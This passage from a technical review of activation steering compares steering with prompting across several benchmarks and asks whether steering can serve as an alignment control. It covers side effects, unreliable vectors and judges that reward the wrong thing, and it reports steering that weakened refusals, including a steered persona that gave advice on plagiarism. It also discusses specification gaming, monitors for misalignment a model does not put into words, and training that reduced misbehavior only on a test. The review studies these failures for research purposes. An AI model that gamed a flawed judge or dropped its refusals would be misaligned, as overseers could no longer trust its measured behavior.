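FLAS beat prompting on AxBench's held-out concepts, but in SteerScope it scores below the DeepSeek-written prompt on both models. Its overall score is also lower, and that score uses only AxBench's three ratings, so SteerScope's longer list of side effects can't be the main reason for the different result.

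A more likely reason is that SteerScope trained FLAS on 500 concepts, while the version that beat prompting had learned from about 16,000. When *Beyond Steering Vector* varied this number for the 2B model, the score on held-out concepts rose steadily and passed prompting's somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. With 500 or 1,900 concepts, longer paths strongly affected how much of the concept appeared. This fits SteerScope's results, where the best path length on the 2B model was 2.5, longer than any used in training.

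Other differences probably contributed. SteerScope cut answers off at 128 tokens, half the limit in the FLAS paper, and DeepSeek-V3.2 may write better prompts than GPT-4o mini, which wrote them for AxBench. But SteerScope tested FLAS on concepts from FLAS's training data, which should have been easier than the held-out test.

SteerScope's ranking is therefore a fair guide for someone who has 500 concepts to train on, but it doesn't show how the fully trained version would do on the wider set of side effects. The same is true for HyperSteer, which was also trained on 500 concepts here and whose held-out scores also rise with the number of training concepts.

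### How much depends on the examples

Yang and colleagues tested how many examples each method needs by retraining it with 6, 12, 36 or 72 examples per concept instead of the usual 144. HyperSteer and difference in means kept a fairly large share of their effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, ReFT-r1 and LoRA needed more.

They also tested whether it matters which examples a method gets. They trained each method on five random sets of 24 examples per concept, then measured the standard deviation of the overall gain across the five. These are the results for the 2B model:

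| | Average overall gain | Variation between sets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-written prompt | 0.79 | 0 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The prompt uses no examples, so its results don't vary with them. Difference in means varies little, but only because it has almost no effect with so few examples. A-PSR's variation is about a fifth of its gain, so an automatic tool that generates new examples on each run could produce a noticeably better or worse intervention from the same description. A-PSR also loses its advantage over prompting on the overall score with 24 examples. On the 9B model, it gained 0.91, while the prompt gained 1.06.

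### Inputs that move the wrong way

Doubts about reliability predate these benchmarks. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of two-option questions and tested them on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they raised the steering strength step by step and measured how fast the model's preference for the wanted option grew. On several sets, the preference moved the wrong way for almost half of the questions. Averaging over questions can hide these failures. If steering raises the preference by 1 on 60 questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40, the average is still an increase of 0.4.

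Part of the variation came from the A/B answer format. The wanted option was A as often as B in the training data, which removed the letter from the contrast. Many vectors still worked better when the wanted option had one particular letter, because the model was not equally easy to steer toward both.

The steering vectors mostly still worked after Tan, Chanin and colleagues changed the system prompt or the user's message, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a limitation because people usually steer a model toward something it would not do otherwise.

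Researchers have since looked for ways to identify unreliable vectors without steering with them. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors work more reliably when the individual pairs of examples point in similar directions and when the positive and negative activations are well separated. The separation finding conflicts with Bas and Novak's result, perhaps because that paper used multiple-choice answers and Bas and Novak used judged text.

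### Which other behaviors change

SteerScope's side effects are mostly losses of ability, but steering can also change the model's manner and judgment. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these changes for 67 behaviors on Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They built a difference-in-means vector for each behavior, steered with it at five strengths, and had another model score every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviors. Depending on the model, 15 to 20 of the vectors did not reliably change the behavior they were built for, so Ong and colleagues used those behaviors only as possible side effects of the other vectors.

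Each working vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviors on average. A typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. It ranges from terse answers to answers in which the model takes initiative, explains in depth and guides the user step by step. A vector for "answer concisely" is therefore likely to make the model less thorough and less helpful in other ways. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the judge's scores mostly reflected something other than length.

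Steering toward each of two behaviors can also have opposite effects on the other. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check, which assumes that steering is safe if two vectors point in different directions, therefore works poorly. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict opposite effects, and the best version of the check explained only 23% of the variation. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector also did not predict how much it would change refusals.

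Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates how an edit affects later layers. Without steering the model, the method correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases it flagged as major side effects. These predictions could help a team decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace testing.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, concentrate on behaviors related to safety. They ran five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 18 datasets in nine areas. The targets included reducing hallucination and reducing social bias. They used two measures:

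effectiveness = (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² in the other areas)

Raising a score from 80% to 90% gives an effectiveness of 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to a perfect score. If steering also raises one unrelated score by 10 points and lowers another by 10, entanglement is 10 points. Squaring the changes keeps them from canceling out, but it also means that improvements count toward entanglement.

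In Siu and colleagues' tests, reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 points. Auto Steer's accuracy losses were much larger. The difference may be because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests. Without this filter, entanglement in their tests often more than doubled.

Social behaviors changed most, such as flattering users, favoring a brand, posing as human or prolonging the conversation. The largest degradation was 76%. Answers to moral and political questions also changed, but not consistently across models. When Siu and colleagues steered against hallucination, political answers shifted by up to 28 points to the left or 25 to the right, depending on the model. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to stay faithful to a given text also weakened its refusals of harmful requests, made it agree more often with toxic statements,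 and lowered its score on moral dilemmas.

Even weak steering had side effects. The methods closed less than 20% of the gap on social bias, but they still changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen unpredictably. In Qwen, reducing stereotyped answers could make it agree more with openly toxic statements.

Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the target situation. This usually gave a better balance between effectiveness and entanglement, but it worked poorly for social bias because the test questions looked so much like ordinary requests that the condition often triggered steering at the wrong time.

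Neither study includes a prompting baseline. An instruction to be concise might also make a model less thorough, so these results show that steering has many side effects, but not that prompting has fewer. SteerScope makes that comparison, but for topics instead of behaviors.

### One strength for every situation

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested whether interventions still work when the prompt changes. They used six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions on behaviors such as sycophancy and hallucination. They chose one strength for each method using separate data, then kept it fixed while they gave the model a role to play, reworded the template or encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

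The table shows the average probability of the target answer on the hallucination questions. CAA's direction is a difference in means taken from multiple-choice answers, and ITI's comes from a classifier.

| | Unsteered | Steered | Role added | Template reworded | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| ITI, Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
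| CAA, Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| ITI, Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

On Llama, adding a role removed more than half of the gain from steering. The loss was smaller on Gemma, and on questions about refusal some changes of this kind increased the target behavior.

The methods do much worse on the benchmark's final pass-or-fail test. To pass, a method must reliably change the behavior, preserve general ability, and keep enough of its effect under the prompt change that weakens it most. Ding and colleagues report results for CAA and ITI on four models, using the refusal questions. None of the eight combinations changed the behavior reliably enough to pass. CAA preserved general ability on every model and ITI on none, and only CAA on Gemma 7B kept enough of its effect when the prompt changed.

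The third requirement is a questionable test of steering. Base64 was the most damaging change in all eight combinations, lowering the probability of the target answer to between 0.46 and 0.51, which is close to guessing between two options. Models of this size may be unable to read Base64. The single pass, CAA on Gemma 7B, is also misleading because its steered score was the lowest of the eight, at 0.58, and so had the least room to fall. The results with added roles and reworded templates are better evidence that a steering strength chosen in one setting may not suit another.

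### What small models can show about larger ones

The largest model in any of these benchmarks has 14 billion parameters. The few results on larger models are mixed. Prompting beat trained vectors on Gemma 3 27B, and Auto Steer lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B a lot, though less than it lowered the 8B model's.

In SteerScope, some trained methods improved more with model size than prompting did, and others improved less. From the 2B to the 9B model, the overall gain in English rose by 0.18 for the DeepSeek-written prompt, 0.23 for A-PSR and 0.33 for HyperSteer, but only 0.13 for ReFT-r1. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. HyperSteer also acts at layer 20 in both models, about three quarters of the way through the smaller one and halfway through the larger, so its improvement may partly come from the change in relative depth. A-PSR avoids this problem because it edits every layer.

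*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives a less favorable picture for steering. It tested difference-in-means vectors on three sizes of Llama 2 and fitted this curve to their largest effect y, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives an effect of 0.21 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.09 for one with 13 billion, and it barely changes for larger models. The proposed explanation is that later computation in a larger model outweighs the vector. However, a curve with three adjustable constants can usually be made to pass through three points, so the fit is not evidence that the effect follows this curve. The decline itself was observed for one simple method on one older family of models.

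Side effects may become less severe as models get larger. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, mostly preserved benchmark accuracy. The paper attributes the drops that did occur to interference between features that share the same directions, and predicts that this interference is worse in smaller models. Siu and colleagues found that methods ranked much the same across Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A small model may therefore be a reasonable guide to which method works best in a somewhat larger model of the same family, but a poor guide to how large the effects will be.

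The way a model reasons could affect steering more than its size does. Most models that reason before answering write their steps as text, but some pass internal states from step to step without writing them down. Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B to reason in each way and steered them during the reasoning. On Llama 3.1, steering changed the sentiment of the answer in 46% of cases with written reasoning and 3% with unwritten reasoning. The vector moved the activations about equally far in both versions, and a simple classifier could still detect the sentiment in the unwritten steps. Most of the effect disappeared when the model switched from reasoning to writing its answer. The two versions have different weights, so the way of reasoning may not be the only cause. Still, an intervention that works on today's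 open-weight models may need to be retested, and perhaps redesigned, for a model that reasons without text.

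## How an intervention can pass the test and miss the specification

A high benchmark score shows that an intervention did what the benchmark measures, which may not be what the user asked for. Meaning can be lost when a model turns the user's description into examples, when software turns the examples into a direction, and when a judge turns the output into a score.

Some of these losses are plain errors. If the playful examples also happen to be shorter, the vector is flawed whether or not anyone scores it. Specification gaming also requires selection. A program tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores best on an imperfect test, which favors candidates that score better than they should. Trying more candidates makes gaming worse but doesn't affect plain errors.

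Suppose a clinic wants its chatbot to "be honest". The staff mean that it should not state things it has reason to doubt and should admit when it doesn't know.

### From the description to the examples

Suppose the clinic's steering tool asks a language model to write two opposed instructions. One is to tell the blunt truth, however unwelcome, and the other is to lie. The resulting answers differ in bluntness as well as truthfulness, and few of them admit ignorance, because neither instruction mentions it. These examples reflect the writing model's interpretation of honesty instead of the clinic's, and the later steps can't recover what the staff meant because they use only the examples.

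Something similar may have happened when Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a vector for lying. They instructed Gemma 3 12B to write "clearly false statements", such as claims about impossible events. A lie normally has to be believable, so these texts are examples of absurdity as much as of lying. When the vector was applied at very high strength, the model's most probable words included "absurd" and "ridiculous". Reversing this vector to make a model honest might only make its statements sound sober, whether or not they are true.

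The format of the examples also affects the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average and none was clearly best, yet their vectors often pointed in different directions. A user therefore can't tell from a good average score which set of examples best matched the description.

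Tone is a likely substitute for the intended trait because it is easy to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that formal tone, informal tone and bullet points were among the ten most effective targets in both models it tested, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least effective. If the clinic's honest examples differ from the dishonest ones in both tone and truthfulness, steering may reproduce the tone more readily, although the paper did not test this. The staff could catch some of these problems by reading a few generated examples, which a fully automatic tool would not have them do.

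### From the examples to the direction

Even when the examples show the right behavior, the vector may capture something else that distinguishes them. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with questions about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. In the examples that produced the vectors, option A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for.

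A vector that captures the meaning "expected" should favor whichever letter now stands for "expected", while one that captures the letter should still favor C. The table shows how far steering moved the models' preference by meaning and by letter, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the original meaning |
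|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in the examples) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vectors mostly favored a letter, and under two of the new letter assignments they moved the model slightly away from the intended meaning. A test that kept the original letters would have missed this and shown a large success. When Gao and colleagues replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, the effect carried over to the corresponding option. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect.

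This does not happen on every task. On moral judgments about everyday actions, the vectors followed the answer's meaning more than its letter. That experiment steered at middle layers, while vectors followed letters mainly at later ones, so the layer may explain part of the difference. Varying the letters in the examples should also help, though Tan, Chanin and colleagues did this and many of their vectors still worked better for one letter.

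New questions in the same format would not have revealed the problem, because they repeat the same letters. A held-out test has to change whatever the vector may have relied on. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes testing on questions that the model already answers correctly and that use the same answer labels. In the paper's main example, Llama 3.2 1B accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice, and it recognized none of the contradictions of this kind. Steering raised its accuracy on these questions to 100%, as long as the software steered only these questions.

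When the software also steered the model on questions where one sentence did follow from the other, accuracy on them fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had mainly made the answer "contradiction" more likely. The perfect score was weak evidence, since a program that always answers "contradiction" would also have achieved it. A check on unrelated tasks such as trivia could also have missed the problem, because "contradiction" is not a possible answer there.

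The clinic could use the same idea by applying the vector on questions that its chatbot already answers honestly. If the vector only adds "I'm not sure", confident and correct answers will become hesitant. Held-out tests like this work well for flaws that somebody has thought of, but each one changes only some of the things a vector might depend on.

### Different vectors can pass the same test

A successful test might seem to show that a vector is the model's own direction for honesty. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Venkatesh and Kurapath (February 2026), argues that it can't, because many different vectors have the same effect. For a small edit at one layer, the model's scores for the next token are approximately

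o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the list of scores without steering, and the matrix J describes how each score responds to each number in the activation. If some direction w has no effect on the scores, then Jw = 0 and

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

so v and v + w steer the model identically. For example, if an activation has two numbers and only the first affects the output, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) are equivalent.

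The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to small edits, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. It also needs a direction w that has no effect on any of the prompts. Because J changes from prompt to prompt, this is a much stronger requirement than having no effect on one.

As evidence that such directions are common, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 prompts varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 possible directions. But 200 activations from any model can vary in at most 199 directions. Guo and colleagues also showed that editing a direction may have a large effect even if activations never vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly verify the link between variation and effect.

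They also tested the claim by steering. For five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they built difference-in-means vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, then added random directions at right angles to them. Classifiers scored how strongly the outputs showed each trait. Adding the random directions changed the average scores by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they considered negligible. Steering with vectors from principal component analysis also produced scores similar to the originals, even when those vectors pointed in very different directions from the difference-in-means vectors.

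However, the added directions changed the next-token scores by 54–84% as much as the steering vector did in Llama, and by 85–105% as much in Qwen. The paper considers these shifts small because replacing the vector with a random one changed the scores more. But replacement should cause a larger change anyway, because it removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects were equally large and unrelated, the change from adding a direction divided by the change from replacing the vector would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. The experiments therefore show that different outputs can get similar trait scores, which is a weaker result than the one in the proof.

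Further evidence suggests that different vectors can produce the same behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors that make a model treat a codename as a function, such as dividing by four. Training runs that differed only in random seed produced vectors with low similarity to each other.

A direction that truly has no effect is harmless for control. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional". A vector that steers successfully is therefore not necessarily the model's representation of honesty. The practical danger is that two vectors can get the same score on the tested prompts and behave differently on others. In one of Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments, the added directions changed the truthfulness score by about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to a noisy classifier.

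A random-direction control tests only whether any disturbance of the same size would have raised the score as much. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues use a stricter control, shuffling the examples' labels before averaging so that the vector comes from the same texts but loses the contrast. If the clinic's honesty vector did no better than these controls, the staff should reject it. But a vector for bluntness would probably beat the controls too, so beating them does not show that a vector captured the right trait.

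### When a prompt and a vector for the same persona disagree

A vector can also produce the described trait and still behave very differently from a prompt with the same description. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models 25 personas defined by the Big Five personality traits. They set each persona either with a short description in the system prompt or by adding a difference-in-means vector for each trait. The models then received about 380 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, counted the unsafe answers. These are the results for two of the personas:

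| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Conscientious and agreeable, by prompt | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Conscientious and agreeable, by steering | 81.8% | 11.5% | 23.5% | 1.5% |
| Careless, by prompt | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| Careless, by steering | 29.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 4.0% |

On Llama, the conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when set by prompting but the most dangerous when set by steering. When asked how to plagiarize without getting caught, the prompted model refused, while the steered model called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and offered strategies. The steered model was organized and eager to help, which fits the description, but not in the way most people would expect of a conscientious person.

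Li and colleagues had another model rate how clearly Llama's answers to 50 everyday requests showed each trait. Of the five steering strengths tested, the one they used matched the prompts most closely overall, so the steering was not simply stronger than the prompt. In a smaller test, steering at a quarter of that strength still made the conscientious persona more dangerous than the careless one. The same reversal appeared in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, but not in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model.

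Li and colleagues' partial explanation is that, in Llama, the conscientiousness vector points slightly away from the direction associated with refusing requests. But the careless persona uses the same vector in reverse, which should have made refusals more likely, and it still raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.3% to 29.5%. Steering any of the five traits in either direction raised Llama's rate above that of the neutral prompt, so part of the damage may come from disturbing the model in any direction. A random-direction control could show how much, but they do not report one.

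Steering may also have produced low rates in Gemma simply because the edits were too small. The main experiments used the same steering strength for every model, and Li and colleagues checked that strength against the prompts only on Llama. Bhandari and Wade found that activation vectors in Gemma 2 9B were about 40 times as long as in Llama 3.1 8B. If Gemma 3 is similar, the edits probably had little effect, which would also explain why every steered persona stayed close to the neutral rate of 10.7%. The study is therefore much better evidence that testing a prompt can't replace a safety test of steering than that Gemma resists steering.

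The tests exposed this failure because they did not name the trait. A judge of conscientiousness could have rated the steered Llama model highly, but the harmful requests showed what the model would do in a situation the description left out. The clinic could similarly mix medical questions that have known answers with questions that nobody could answer from the information given. It could then measure honesty, without mentioning it, by counting false statements and admissions of ignorance.

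Even these tests can miss unmentioned behaviors that nobody chose to test, and their scoring can be wrong. In *Persona Non Grata*, the classifier often marked incoherent text as unsafe because it contained harmful fragments, although the unsafe answers from the conscientious persona were coherent. Comparing the directions of vectors gives only limited help in choosing what to test. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction was correlated with changes in how often jailbreaks succeeded, but Ong and colleagues found that similarity to a refusal vector did not predict changes in refusals.

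### From the output to the score

Judges often check whether a concept is present, and a text can contain a concept without showing the behavior, as Auto Steer's answer did when it repeated words about creativity. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to count any text with a word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. When they steered a small Gemma model toward evil, the judge counted texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. The measured amount of evil therefore rose at low strengths, dipped, and then rose again. Stricter instructions, with gloomy but harmless texts as negative examples, removed most of the false rise.

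Comparing a judge with a person does not catch this kind of mistake if both use the same loose definition. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) counts an answer as a success if it contains or relates to the concept. By that definition, a chatbot that praised honesty while giving false medical advice would count as a success. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 94% of answers, but the annotator used the same definition, so the agreement shows that the judge applied the definition correctly, not that the definition describes the intended behavior.

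A judge's instructions can also leave out what the specification requires. The judge in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) rates behaviors such as focusing on short-term rewards, and its prompt excludes factual correctness from the rating. This makes sense for those behaviors, but if an automatic tool reused the prompt to rate honesty, the judge would ignore false statements.

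A judge may also give a good score to text that has broken down. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people change it. At strength 2, a fluent answer received the top corrigibility score of 5 on a scale from −5 to 5. At strength 10, the answer to the same prompt was degenerate and received the lowest fluency score, but still got 3 for corrigibility. The paper therefore filters answers by fluency.

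How well judges agree with people depends on what they judge. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorted outputs into understeered, successful and oversteered, for concepts such as using emojis. Its judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a judge found 98% of the SAE feature effects that a human annotator saw, and about 10% of the effects it reported were false alarms. The annotator read the judge's description of each effect first, which may have raised the agreement.

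Agreement was lower for values. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), people and the judge compared pairs of answers for how much they emphasized a value. Agreement between the judge and people was 0.51 on the same kind of scale, and agreement among the people was 0.41. A better judge can't fully solve this problem, because people who read the same description disagree about which answer fits it. Judging honesty is probably more like judging a value than judging emoji use.

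Even for refusals, which seem easy to recognize, the measured rate depends on the counting method. The judge in *Genesis Steering* (2026) marked 46.3% of 28,400 answers to harmless requests as refusals, while a search of the same answers for typical refusal phrases found 34.4%. Neither figure is clearly right, because the phrase search would miss refusals in unusual wording and the judge may have counted some partial answers as refusals.

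Using several judges is a common safeguard. In *MetaSteer* (2026), three models from different companies scored the same steered outputs. Some were more lenient than others, but they largely agreed on which steering methods were better. A second judge can show whether a ranking depends on which model does the scoring. It helps less when the instructions are bad, because judges that are all told "any related word is enough" will tend to make the same mistake.

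### When selection makes the miss worse

All these errors become more serious when a program uses the judge's score to choose an intervention. Suppose the clinic's judge gives credit for every "I may be wrong", and strong steering adds this phrase to true and false statements alike. The numbers below are invented ratings of the chatbot's honesty out of 10.

| Strength | Judge's score | Actual honesty |
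|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 7 | 5 |
| 30 | 8 | 3 |

A program that tries only strengths 0 and 10 chooses 10, which makes the chatbot more honest, but one that tries all four strengths chooses 30, which is worse than no steering. The judge has the same flaw in both cases, but the wider search finds a setting where the flaw matters. This would be specification gaming, even though neither the program nor the chatbot intends to deceive anyone.

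New test requests would not fix this. They correct for a strength that scored well on the tuning requests by chance, but the judge would overrate the phrase on new requests too. The clinic would need a different measure for the final test, such as the questions with known answers, and would have to keep it out of the search. Otherwise the program would also select for that measure's flaws.

Gaming is possible in much of steering research because many methods use a judge to choose strengths or training answers. Yang and colleagues choose one strength for each method by the judge's overall score on the full set of test requests, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. HyperSteer and FLAS do not train on a judge's scores, but they still learn from text written by the model that grades them.

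The judge in Goodfire's pirate example still gave high scores at a strength that made every factual claim false, and Perin and colleagues' search for high trait scores picked *evil* edits that barely met their coherence limit. These cases are only indirect evidence, because neither shows that a search made an intervention miss its target.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports failures in a neighboring field, AI agents that improve themselves using a judge's feedback. The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a result that a human expert rated 2, and in another case it treated a typo as more serious than a three-year commercial commitment. The paper also lists ways the optimizer responds badly to such errors. These agents can change much more than a steering strength, so gaming may be easier for them than for a program that picks from 14 settings.

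To demonstrate specification gaming in steering, researchers would have to vary how many candidates a program tries and compare the judge's scores with an independent measure. If the judge's scores kept rising with more candidates while the independent measure fell, selection would be the likely cause. Judges' errors and confounded vectors are documented failures. Specification gaming by automatic steering tools is also plausible, but none of these studies made the comparison needed to demonstrate it.

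## Whether such interventions should serve as controls for alignment

A control for alignment has to keep a model's behavior close to what people intend, including in untested situations. Steering could help in three ways. An operator could steer a model while it serves users. A developer could use steering vectors in training to influence what the model learns. An evaluator could steer a model during a safety test to see how it behaves when it does not recognize the test. Each use needs different evidence, since a side effect that would harm a product's users may matter little in an experiment.

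### The advantages claimed for steering

In November 2024, Goodfire argued that developers can't build reliable software on a model they can't edit or debug. It said that rewriting the prompt soon brings diminishing returns, and that each change tends to break something that worked before. Goodfire was selling an alternative to prompting, so its claims need checking. It has since withdrawn that service but still has a commercial interest in the research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with the company.

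One claim is that steering, unlike prompting, can be adjusted by degrees. But a small increase in strength can still turn a rare behavior into the usual one, so an operator who wants a little more caution from a model needs to know the strength at which this happens.

Steering is also reversible, but only in its effect on the model. If a steered agent deletes a file or sends an email, switching off the vector does not undo the action.

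Goodfire also argues that a prompt tries to activate the right features indirectly, while steering sets them directly and so does not depend on the model following an instruction. The best support comes from RePS, whose vectors kept working when users tried to persuade the model to break a rule, although those users were not trying to get around a vector.

A single direction could both measure a trait and change it, as Chen and colleagues intended their persona vectors to do. An operator could use a vector to monitor flattery and subtract it when the reading rises. However, a vector can be almost perfect for detecting a behavior yet barely produce it.

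Using one vector for both jobs at once creates a further problem. If v has length one and the software subtracts it at strength α, the reading at that layer becomes

h' · v = (h − αv) · v = h · v − α

Steering at strength 5 lowers a reading of 7 to 2, even if the answer flatters the user as much as before. So the operator needs a separate measure, such as the text itself or a direction built from different data, to tell whether steering worked.

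### In deployment, alongside prompts and training

A deployed model normally has safety training and a system prompt already, so the case for steering depends on which problems these leave unsolved. Safety training has gaps. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that training a model on cases resembling a misalignment test reduced misbehavior on that test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

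These failures are a reason to look for other tools, but they do not show that steering would generalize better. Steering vectors have failed in similar ways, such as by capturing the letter that labels an answer instead of the answer's meaning. Better training may also fix some of these failures. Anthropic improved models' results on tests very different from the training data by teaching the models to explain why some actions are better than others, and by training them on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well.

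Lindsey's team now focuses more on reading activations than on changing them in deployed models. Its priorities are to monitor for misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behavior. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text could miss more. This strengthens the case for using steering vectors to measure activations. A person can review a monitor's false alarm, while a mistaken edit affects the answer immediately.

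Side effects are the main argument against steering a deployed model. In SteerScope, no activation method expressed a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without doing more damage, and in SteeringSafety, steering toward one safety goal sometimes weakened another. Side effects can also be surprising. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes emotion vectors built from stories about characters with particular feelings. Steering with positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering with negative ones reduced them. A developer who specified "be cheerful" for an agent with access to files would be unlikely to test whether the steering made it delete data.

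Access to internals is a more practical obstacle. Only whoever runs a model can steer it through its internals, so customers of a closed model depend on its provider to offer steering and keep offering it. They could move a written prompt to another company's model with little work, but a steering vector generally has to be rebuilt for each new model.

Steering also gives power to whoever writes the specification. An auditor can read a system prompt, but a steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers whose meaning is uncertain even to its maker. In one of Goodfire's examples, a support chatbot gives larger discounts to people whose anger it has detected, so polite customers pay more without knowing why. Another example is making a model engage in ways it previously wouldn't. That may be harmless for a fictional character, but the same technique could weaken a refusal that protects someone.

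Providers can restrict such uses, but doing so also gives them power. Goodfire removed harmful features from its dictionary, filtered what users sent and received, and decided case by case which safety researchers could study the removed features. With an open-weight model, nobody can enforce such limits. Operators could at least publish the specification, the examples and the test results along with the vector.

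To justify steering in deployment, a developer would have to show that it reduces a particular harm in the deployed model more than the best available prompt or further training does. The tests should not name the target trait, and they should include long conversations and attackers who know about the steering vector. The developer would also have to measure refusals, honesty and ordinary abilities separately. SteerScope and SteeringSafety each provide part of this evidence for small models, and so far that evidence does not favor steering as a general safeguard. A narrower use is easier to defend, such as an edit that applies only when a separate monitor detects a specific danger and the alternative is to stop the answer.

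### In training, as part of the reward

Bhalla and colleagues move the intervention into training, so the finished model needs no steering when it runs. Their work comes from Goodfire, which again has an interest in the result, although the paper reports several failures.

They work on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The usual goal is to earn a high reward r without moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best solution is

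new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. The reward is a single number, so it mixes everything that makes people prefer an answer. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, the model learns flattery along with helpfulness. *Reward shaping* subtracts a score for the unwanted trait:

r' = r − λs

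Here s measures how strongly the answer shows the trait, for example by how far its activations lie along a steering vector, and λ is the weight of the correction.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a flattering answer and a plain one. The flattering answer earns a reward of 2 and has a trait score of 1.5, while the plain one earns 1 and has a trait score of 0. With β = 1, training gives:

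| Weight λ | Reward for flattery | Reward for the plain answer | Probability of flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
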